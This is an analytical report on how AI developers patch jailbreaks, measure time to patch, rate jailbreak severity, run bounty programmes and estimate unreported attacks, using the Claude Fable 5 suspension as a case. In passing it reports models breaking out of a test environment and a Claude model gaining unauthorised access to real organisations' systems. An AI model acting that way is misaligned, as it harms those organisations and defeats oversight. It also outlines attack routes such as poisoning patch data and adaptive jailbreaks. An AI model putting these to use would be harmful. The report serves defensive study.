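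Updating a classifier can also make it worse on the kind of data it handled before. After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% on that original kind of data, compared with 80% for the best alternative. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches with the share of requests it flags that are harmful, so it falls when the classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests.

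### Patches without retraining

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget what it learned earlier. The objection is weaker for guard fine-tuning, which changes a separate classifier instead of a large model. Their alternative is to keep a collection of known attacks paired with safe responses. When a request arrives, the system finds similar attacks in the collection and shows them to the model before it answers.

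In a preliminary study on three small open models, four relevant examples brought the average attack success rate below 10%. The developer could cover a new attack by adding a few examples to the collection that the system searches. For two of the three attack families tested, the system almost always found relevant examples once the collection contained eight to 16 of them, even among tens of thousands of others.

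Chen and colleagues report no loss of ability on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Those tests can show whether a model has become worse at ordinary tasks, but few of their questions resemble an attack, so they are a poor check on whether the model now refuses harmless questions about topics such as chemistry or computer security.

Other systems store attacks as they find them. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a defence that pairs each detected jailbreak with a refusal and uses the pairs for further training. The system in *From static to adaptive* (2025) first puts new cases in a temporary memory that it doesn't use for detection, and moves only confirmed attacks or high-quality examples to permanent memory. This reduces the risk that one mistaken label will lead to more. Both systems can learn from an attack only after detecting it.

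A developer can also generate new attacks itself instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continually against an automated attacker, which keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, but that figure is hard to judge without a false-positive rate.

### Repeated patches in a working product

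Most of these experiments used stored data, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated patches to a commercial classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses to screen requests to its customers' AI systems. The patches addressed new jailbreak techniques and harmful requests on subjects the classifier had never learned to recognise, such as gambling.

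Staff first confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Three language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. Using several models adds variety and helps when one refuses to write an attack. When the threat is a new harmful subject, every harmless sample closely resembles a harmful request. In the gambling case, the harmless samples included requests for material that discourages gambling, so the classifier had to learn more than to block any mention of gambling.

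Another part of the system checks the labels and runs the current classifier on the samples. It keeps every sample that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. When the researchers trained without the easy samples, the F1 score fell by eight or nine points in both cases they tested, and false positives in the gambling case rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

In each round, the system trains a new classifier from the same starting model, using the data kept from every earlier round. It automatically deploys a classifier that scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier threat. Otherwise, it runs a corrective training stage or generates new data. If a second attempt fails, staff take over.

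From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the samples were weak in that language too. A round took 16 to 24 hours from when staff began confirming the threat, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

The published results follow six of the threats. The table gives the F1 score, out of 100, at different points in the sequence of patches:

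| Threat, in order of patching | Original version | Just before its own patch | Just after | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Territorial misinformation | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play framing | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

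The patches lasted, since later rounds barely changed the scores on earlier threats. But before a threat received its own patch, the earlier patches together had raised its score by only three to 11 points. The score for the last threat was still 69 after five rounds, and a patch aimed at that threat raised it to 97. A developer that has patched many reported jailbreaks may therefore still be poorly protected against one that nobody has reported.

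Improving a classifier's performance on known attacks can make it worse on others. In the fifth round, the corrective training stage raised the scores on all five threats the system had already learned, but lowered the score on the sixth, which the system had not yet seen, from 73 to 69. A single round doesn't show that such losses are common, but it is a good reason to test patches on unfamiliar attacks too.

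Ming and colleagues also tested the final classifier on their reproductions of three published jailbreak techniques. It scored 94, 97 and 92, slightly below its scores on attacks from Sangfor's own traffic. This suggests that the patches cover more than the examples staff had collected. However, nobody designed these attacks to get around the patched classifier, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges.

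### The effect on ordinary users

A patch can also reduce false positives. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones in the same test. After the patch, it caught 98% and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones. The original classifier had treated the role-play format itself as a sign of harm, and the new training data corrected this by including innocent uses of role-play.

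These rates come from tests built around particular threats, so they don't show how often customers encountered refusals. A developer needs a large sample of ordinary traffic to measure that. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, raising the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points would block 10,000 more requests daily.

Small increases can also add up. If each patch blocks another 0.02% of harmless requests, each release will look only slightly worse than the one before, but 50 patches will add one percentage point. Protection against old attacks can decline in the same way. Sangfor's rule allows a loss of five points per round on each earlier threat, so protection against the first threat could have fallen by 25 points over the next five rounds without violating the rule. It actually fell by less than one point. A developer can prevent gradual losses by comparing every new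 version with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous release.

### Attackers who respond to a patch

Researchers who design attacks around a particular published defence can often get past it. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), such attacks succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. Rapid response gives attackers a second target, its training data, which comes from outsiders' reports. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed in a laboratory version of the method that a few corrupted reports can make the patched classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

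A bounty programme should therefore treat reports as untrusted. Staff should check more than whether a reported jailbreak works, because the developer trains mostly on variants generated from it. They can inspect a sample of those variants and limit how much of the training data comes from any one participant. Ming and colleagues keep a person in charge of confirming each threat, partly to make the system harder to corrupt.

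The person who reported a jailbreak is well placed to test the patch because they understand the technique and may have ideas for changing it. A developer could give them the patched version before release and pay for any altered attack that works. It could also give that version to someone who has not seen the original report, to reduce the risk that all the testers try the same changes.

Anthropic's 2025 public challenge gives a rough idea of how much work such changes can take. The four people who answered all eight questions averaged about 50 hours each. After they had answered seven, the last question still took each of them at least three hours of active work. They were adapting their techniques to a new question, not a new classifier, so adapting to a patch could take more or less work.

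Retest results should include the time spent as well as the outcome. If a participant needed 50 hours to find a jailbreak and only two to get past the patch, the patch slowed that person only slightly. If they work for another 50 hours and fail, the developer has much better evidence that it has blocked the technique and not just the examples in the report.

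## Measuring time to patch

A developer that says it patched a jailbreak in two days has measured the time between two moments, and it had some choice about both. A jailbreak's history contains at least five moments at which the clock could start or stop:

| Moment | What happens | How the developer can date it |
|---|---|---|
| First working use | Someone gets prohibited help with the technique | By searching old conversations, if it kept them |
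| Report or detection | An outsider sends a report, or monitoring raises an alert | From the timestamp |
| Confirmation | Staff reproduce the jailbreak and decide that it matters | From its own case records |
| First mitigation | The developer limits the damage, for example with a rough filter or by taking the model offline | From its release records |
| Verified fix | A patch passes tests on altered versions of the technique and runs on every product that offers the model | From the day the last product passes |

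Time to patch is normally measured from the report to a deployed fix, because the developer's own records contain both dates. The figure can still change a lot depending on which events are chosen as the start and end. Suppose staff confirm a report on day 3, add a rough filter on day 4 and finish a verified fix on day 14. The developer could truthfully say that it acted within a day of confirming the problem, or that the repair took two weeks.

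The rough filter offers some protection, but less than its block rate suggests. If it stops 90% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has about an 88% chance of at least one success. A persistent attacker can therefore keep using the jailbreak until the verified fix is in place.

A developer may also patch its products on different days. If it patches its chat application on day two and the version it sells through a cloud provider on day nine, an attacker with access to both can use the jailbreak until day nine.

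### The time before the report

The exposure window runs from a jailbreak's first working use to the deployed fix. If someone starts using a jailbreak 60 days before the developer receives a report, and the developer then takes two days to fix it, the window is 62 days. Halving the fix time would shorten the window by one day, or less than 2%, while halving the time before the report would shorten it by 30 days, or 48%. In this case, better monitoring or an easier way to send reports would help far more than a faster patch.

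But harm also depends on how many people use the jailbreak each day, so a fast patch matters more when a technique spreads. Suppose two people a day use the jailbreak during the 60 days it is private. On the day of the report, someone also posts it online, and 500 people a day use it until the fix two days later. That makes 120 uses before the report and 1,000 after it. Halving the fix time would now prevent 500 of the 1,120 uses, or about 45%.

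Fast patching is therefore most useful against techniques that are public or about to become public. It does little against a technique that a small group has kept secret for months, because most of its use happens before the developer learns of it.

### Reports that are still open

Developers can calculate an average patch time only from closed cases, so the average tends to leave out the slow ones. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A report like that may never get a fix date, which would keep it out of the average.

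Suppose a developer receives ten reports and fixes six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8 days. The other four are still open, one for 3 days and the rest for 20, 30 and 40 days. The developer can truthfully announce an average patch time of three days, even though three reports have been open for at least 20 days.

Counting all four open cases as fixed today would raise the average to about 11 days. That is still too low, because these cases will take longer to fix than the time they have already been open.

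Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this kind of problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so that nobody knows how long they will live. An open case counts as evidence that the fix takes at least as long as the case has been open. In the most common version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the analyst looks at each day on which a fix arrived, calculates what share of the cases followed up to that day stayed open, and multiplies the shares together:

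| Days since the report | Open cases followed this long | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

The case that has been open for three days counts in the first two rows, then drops out because nobody knows yet whether the developer will fix it by day four. By this estimate, about half of all reports get a fix within four days and 36% remain open after eight. Someone who looked only at the closed cases would conclude that two-thirds get a fix within two days and all within eight.

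Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the method still depends on honest record-keeping. If a developer closes old reports without fixing the jailbreaks and deletes those reports from the data, the estimated time to patch will again be too short. The reports should stay in the data as unfixed unless staff decided that the jailbreak was invalid.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a separate case. Suppose it patches a jailbreak in two days, someone gets past the patch with a small change on day 20, and the developer blocks that version on day 22. It could record two cases of two days each, or one case of 22 days. Recording one case is better if the small change would have worked all along, since the first patch never stopped the technique.

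Survival analysis can't include jailbreaks the developer doesn't know about. This distorts exposure windows even more than patch times. If a model has been on sale for 90 days, no recorded exposure window can be longer than 90 days, and a jailbreak that will stay hidden for a year isn't in the data yet. A new model will therefore tend to have shorter recorded windows than an old one, even if its safeguards are no better. Comparing models at the same age removes part of this effect.

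### Dating the first use

Once a developer has trained a classifier to recognise a reported technique, it can run the classifier over conversations from before the report. The earliest confirmed match gives an estimate of when people started using the technique.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a similar search for a different kind of problem. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The review shows that old transcripts can reveal events a developer missed at the time, although none of these cases involved a jailbreak.

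Searching customer conversations is harder because there are so many of them. Suppose a developer has stored 100 million conversations, of which 20 used the jailbreak successfully, and the classifier catches 90% of the real uses and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other conversations. It would flag 18 real uses and about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 560 would be correct.

At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to check them all. Finding the date of first use takes less work, because the reviewer can check the flags in date order and stop at the first real one. If the real uses are spread evenly among the flags, the first will turn up after about 530 flags on average, or 44 hours. The developer can reduce the work further by having another model check whether the answer in each flagged conversation contained prohibited help. This also removes failed attempts,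 which don't count as working uses.

There is a 10% chance that the classifier missed the first use. If the 20 uses were spread evenly over 60 days, missing the first would make the estimated date only about three days late. But people may have started with a cruder version of the technique that looks different from the one in the report. The classifier would be more likely to miss those early uses, and the estimated date could then be weeks late.

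The search also needs stored conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Such monitoring can catch misuse it recognises at the time, but a developer that keeps no copy of a conversation can't recheck it later with a better classifier. Keeping more data would make first use easier to date, but it would reduce customers' privacy, and in the example above reviewers would have to look at hundreds or thousands of harmless conversations.

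Even a perfect archive would help only with techniques the developer already knows about. The new classifier can date earlier uses of the reported jailbreak and perhaps its close variants, but it would probably miss a different jailbreak in the same archive.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is an unusually public example of a jailbreak being reported and patched. Anthropic released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, meant for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

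Amazon reportedly shared its findings with Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon called US government officials on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States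 and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

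The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic expects any information that gets through to lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the patch increased the number of blocked coding requests.

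According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But they judged both the old and new safeguards this way, so their judgment is little evidence of how much the patch improved them.

### How long the Fable 5 patch took

Ordinary users could have used the technique on Fable 5 for at most about three and a half days, from its release on 9 June until its suspension on the evening of 12 June. The patched model became available 19 days after the order.

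Those 19 days are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can patch a model, because they include negotiations with the government. Training and checking a classifier can take much less time. Sangfor's system, for example, needed 16 to 24 hours for a round of patching. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the date it finished its new classifier, so the technical work may have taken two days or two weeks.

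It is also unclear when to start measuring the time to patch. If Amazon told Anthropic first, Anthropic learned of the jailbreak before the government acted, but the reports give no exact time. Anthropic initially said it had only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A jailbreak is hard to reproduce from a verbal description. Within three days of the order, however, Anthropic had a written report it could show an outside expert.

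A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, the government cared more about the time to the first mitigation than the time to a verified fix. CNAS likewise writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's source disputes that the company had enough information to act.

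Withdrawing a model is the fastest mitigation and stops every jailbreak on it at once. It also takes the model away from every legitimate user, so a developer that withdrew its model after each report could have very short exposure windows but a product that nobody can depend on. Developers that publish patch times should say whether the model stayed in service.

Nobody has published a date for the first working use of the prompt, and it would probably be hard to find one. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and read Amazon's paper, said the prompt was a simple request to fix some code (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). If she is right, many programmers may have typed something similar on the day of the release with no harmful purpose. Staff searching old conversations would then find many matches and have to decide which counted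 as jailbreaks.

### Later claims about Fable 5

The 99% figure applies only to Amazon's technique, so other claims about Fable 5 need separate tests. In the week of the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic rejected the claim. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that neither side had fully disclosed the technical details. 0DIN described its eleven jailbreaks as a baseline from before the Amazon story and planned to retest the model after its return. Running the same eleven techniques on the old and new versions would help show whether the new classifier stopped more than the one technique it was built for.

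On 30 June, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. But in earlier tests, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic counted this as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported on 29 July that FAR.AI had failed to find a jailbreak using publicly documented techniques. This is the strongest outside evidence from after the model's return, but we can infer little from it about whether someone could adapt Amazon's technique to get past the new classifier.

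### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got only as far as the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless.

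Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged that Techzine had few of the specifics.

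The government described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS, and treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, what the underlying model could do once someone got past the safeguards mattered more than the particular vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

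Anthropic's tests address only part of that concern. They show that other models could also find the vulnerabilities in the report, but not that the technique would have failed on harder ones. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 still didn't find them, Anthropic's view would be much more convincing. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

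The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of the work as routine and defensive. Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and it classed exploit development as high-risk and allowed only simpler vulnerability finding. The demonstration is probably not dangerous, since a small model can reproduce it, but it belongs to a category that Anthropic means to block.

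The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the reported outputs did little harm. It is less clear what else the technique could have produced, and most outsiders can't check because they haven't seen the report. Anthropic gave it to Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read it.

### The draft severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate such findings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the result to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from Anthropic has four axes:

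| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up experts, and could cause severe harm |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
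| Ease of weaponization: how much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a couple of tries |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another that the developer hasn't fixed.

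A jailbreak's level can change while the developer is working on a patch. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that let a model find it would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The level can also rise suddenly. A jailbreak reported in confidence has the lowest discoverability score, but it gets the highest if someone posts it online the next day. A developer that sets its deadlines by severity should therefore rescore open reports.

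The Fable 5 dispute is mostly about the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything the technique unlocked, the gain was zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 overall, even though anyone could have typed the prompt. If the government was right that the technique unlocked some of Mythos's special abilities, the simplicity of the prompt would raise the level. The scale makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but graders still need to test the technique on hard tasks to determine the score.

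CNAS proposed a different set of axes before Anthropic published its draft. One of them, depth, covers whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this, so a technique that fails after the first answer could get a similar rating to one that keeps working for days, unless graders account for the difference elsewhere.

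In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it also has four components, scored from zero to three, which closely resemble Anthropic's. Capability gain again carries the most weight, and it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. The forum says that a jailbreak that gets a zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the ratings are meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

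### The reporting programme and response commitments

With the redeployment, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that it pays nothing and lets participants publish their findings at an agreed time. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, nevertheless calls it a bug bounty.

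Patch times are easier to check when researchers are allowed to publish. A researcher can state when they reported a technique and when it stopped working for them, and readers can compare those dates with the developer's. The confidentiality terms of Anthropic's standing programme prevent this, so outsiders have only Anthropic's figures, if it publishes any.

Anthropic also committed to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks. It is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for independent testing.

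These commitments don't specify a time in hours or days. The promise of an immediate response applies only after confirmation, so it doesn't limit how long staff may take to judge the severity. It also covers preliminary mitigations but sets no date for a verified fix. Constant monitoring should reduce how long a report waits to be read, which could matter a great deal for one sent on a Friday night. The example describes an attack already under way, when much of the harm may have already happened.

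A fixed deadline has drawbacks too. A developer that must deploy a fix within 48 hours may choose a blunt filter that blocks many harmless requests, or announce a fix before testing it on altered versions of the jailbreak. Separate targets for reading a report, confirming it, limiting the damage and verifying the fix would reduce this pressure, because staff could do the first three quickly and spend longer verifying the fix.

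In traditional software security, outside researchers put some pressure on vendors by agreeing to keep a flaw secret for only a few months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that with jailbreaks, developers set the timetable alone and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. They want their proposed clearing house to publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. They suggest that regulators could eventually base mandatory deadlines on such a system.

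Ideally, developers would publish patch times separately for each severity level. Suppose a developer takes one day to fix each of 95 minor jailbreaks and 20 days to fix each of five critical ones. Its overall average is just under two days, even though every jailbreak that could cause serious harm stayed open for 20.

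## Estimating attacks that nobody reports

Payout counts and patch times cover only the jailbreaks that people report. A developer can use reported jailbreaks to estimate unreported ones only if people who report jailbreaks search for them in much the same way as people who don't report them.

Suppose 20 jailbreaks work on a model. Bounty participants report ten of them, and the developer patches those ten and no others. A criminal group has found four of the 20. How many of its four still work depends on how its methods compare with the participants':

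| How the group searches | Its jailbreaks that participants also reported | Its jailbreaks that still work |
|---|---|---|
| With the participants' methods, so it finds the same easy attacks | 4 | 0 |
| In a way unrelated to theirs | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| With methods that no participant uses | 0 | 4 |

The developer pays for ten jailbreaks in every case, so its records can't show which row is true.

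### Why reporters might find the same attacks

People who attack models learn from the same public material as people who test them. FAR.AI found its hundreds of universal jailbreaks mostly by combining public techniques, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Criminals can read the same posts and try the same combinations. Boko Haram's reported training in jailbreaking suggests that some malicious users are taught techniques rather than inventing them. A technique that many people learn is more likely to reach someone who reports it.

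Researchers working independently sometimes arrive at similar attacks. In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was building a tool for AI safety research when he noticed that he could turn one of its prompts into a universal jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, separately developed one that disguised requests in a similar way. Barton-Cooper later found that other people had already documented every component of his jailbreak.

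There may also be enough well-meaning searchers to find most of what criminals find. If 2,000 of them look for a particular hidden jailbreak, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. But if only one finder in ten reports it, the chance that the developer hears about it falls to about 18%.

### Why silent finders might have different attacks

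Bounty participants look for what the programme pays for. Someone who wants help breaking into a bank has no use for a prompt that gets a model to answer OpenAI's biology questions. That person may be content with a technique that works one time in 20 and uses a route the bounty didn't cover.

A criminal group can also search for longer than a contest lasts, hire specialists and build its own tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs to know only whether the safeguards blocked each input. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. AISI told the developers about its method, but a criminal group with a similar tool would have found attacks that people working by hand rarely find and kept them secret.

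Some attacks go unreported because their finders want to use or sell them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it.

Other finders would report if the terms were different. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the technique behind it. In their experience, a report often reaches the right team only if the finder knows someone there.

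Many jailbreakers publish on the social network X instead of accepting a confidentiality agreement. In an online discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, one user said the subject closely matched their interests but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". One comment can't show how many skilled people stayed away, but a developer could find out by asking people who decline an invitation why they did.

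Which attacks a developer could bring in depends on why the finder is silent:

| Why the finder is silent | What might produce a report |
|---|---|
| They want to use the jailbreak | Nothing the programme offers, so the developer has to detect the misuse itself |
| They can sell it for more than the reward | A larger reward, for some sellers |
| They won't accept permanent secrecy | A channel that allows publication after a fix |
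| They have nowhere to send it | A public reporting address that staff read |
| They don't realise that the prompt gets past a safeguard | Monitoring, since the finder has no reason to write |

Better bounty terms can raise the number of reports even if the safeguards stay the same. They would do least to encourage reports from the people most likely to cause harm.

Developers can also leave the reports they receive unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may prefer not to reply because a written record of the risk could help someone sue it for negligence. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and an understaffed safety team could also be the cause.

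### The jailbreak that Pliny said he was withholding

In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but kept the technique to himself, so outsiders have only his word for it. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected his June claim about Claude Fable 5. That earlier claim came with examples that outsiders could examine.

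The claim is still plausible, because Pliny has a long record of publishing jailbreaks and has turned down bounty money before. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with him and a colleague, covers why he didn't compete for the $30,000 in prizes in Anthropic's 2025 challenge. He complained about software bugs, faulty judging and changing rules, and wanted the contest data to be public. The two belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that turns down work if it can't publish the data. A higher reward alone would probably not persuade people with these views to report jailbreaks.

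If Pliny does have such a jailbreak, it doesn't appear in any developer's payout count or patch times. Developers can't match it to a technique they already know, so they can't tell whether an earlier patch has stopped it. The claim also doesn't show how many other people have jailbreaks and keep them secret.

An independent tester such as AISI could check a claim like this without learning the prompt, by choosing the harmful questions and reading the answers. But using the prompt on a hosted model sends it to the developer's servers, where staff might find it by searching stored conversations. A finder who wants to keep the technique from the developer therefore risks exposing it each time they demonstrate or use it.

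The finder could also add some random characters to the prompt and publish a cryptographic hash of the result, a short code computed from the text. Nobody could practically recover the text from the code. If the finder later revealed the prompt and the added characters, anyone could confirm that the finder had the prompt when the hash was published. That would help date the start of the exposure window, though it wouldn't prove that the prompt had worked at the time.

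### Estimating a total from two teams

Two red teams can estimate the number of jailbreaks with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch a second sample. If 40% of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish.

Suppose two teams attack the same safeguards without sharing information. One finds 12 jailbreaks, the other finds ten, and four appear on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the jailbreaks that exist, the total is 12 divided by 0.4, which is 30. The usual formula gives the same result:

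estimated total = (first team's finds × second team's finds) / finds in common = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams found 18 different jailbreaks between them (12 + 10 − 4), so the estimate implies that 12 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If there were 30 equally findable jailbreaks, and one team found 12 and the other found 10, they would have between two and six in common about 95% of the time. Two in common would give an estimate of 60, and six would give 20.

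The safeguards must also stay the same for the formula to work. If the developer patches the first team's 12 jailbreaks before the second team starts, the teams will find no jailbreaks in common and the formula will divide by zero. Both teams should therefore attack the same version of the safeguards.

### When some attacks are much harder to find

The formula works only if every jailbreak is equally easy to find, or if the jailbreaks that are easy for one team to find are no easier than the rest for the other team. In practice, both teams are likely to find the obvious ones.

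Suppose there are 50 jailbreaks. Ten are easy, and each team finds each of them with probability 0.8. The other 40 are hard, and each team finds each of them with probability 0.05. The expected counts are:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that exist | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Found by each team | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Found by both teams | 6.4 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Found by neither team | 0.4 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

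The formula gives 10 × 10 / 6.5, or about 15 jailbreaks in total. The teams have already found 13.5 different ones on average, so the developer would conclude that only one or two remain, when about 36 do. The estimate is too low because the overlap comes almost entirely from the easy attacks.

In theory, the developer could fix this by estimating the two kinds separately. The expected counts give 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10 easy jailbreaks and 2 × 2 / 0.1 = 40 hard ones, which is correct. But in a real test, the teams would have no hard jailbreak in common about nine times out of ten, so the formula would give no estimate for the hard ones. The developer would also need a way to tell which of the jailbreaks found were hard.

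The estimate can also be too high if the teams specialise in very different methods. Suppose 20 jailbreaks rely on disguised wording and 20 on long conversations. One team finds each of the first kind with probability 0.5 and each of the second with probability 0.1, and the other team has the opposite strengths. On average, each team finds 12 jailbreaks and they have two in common, so the formula gives 72 when the true total is 40. Two teams trained in the same place, by contrast, will tend to produce an estimate that is too low.

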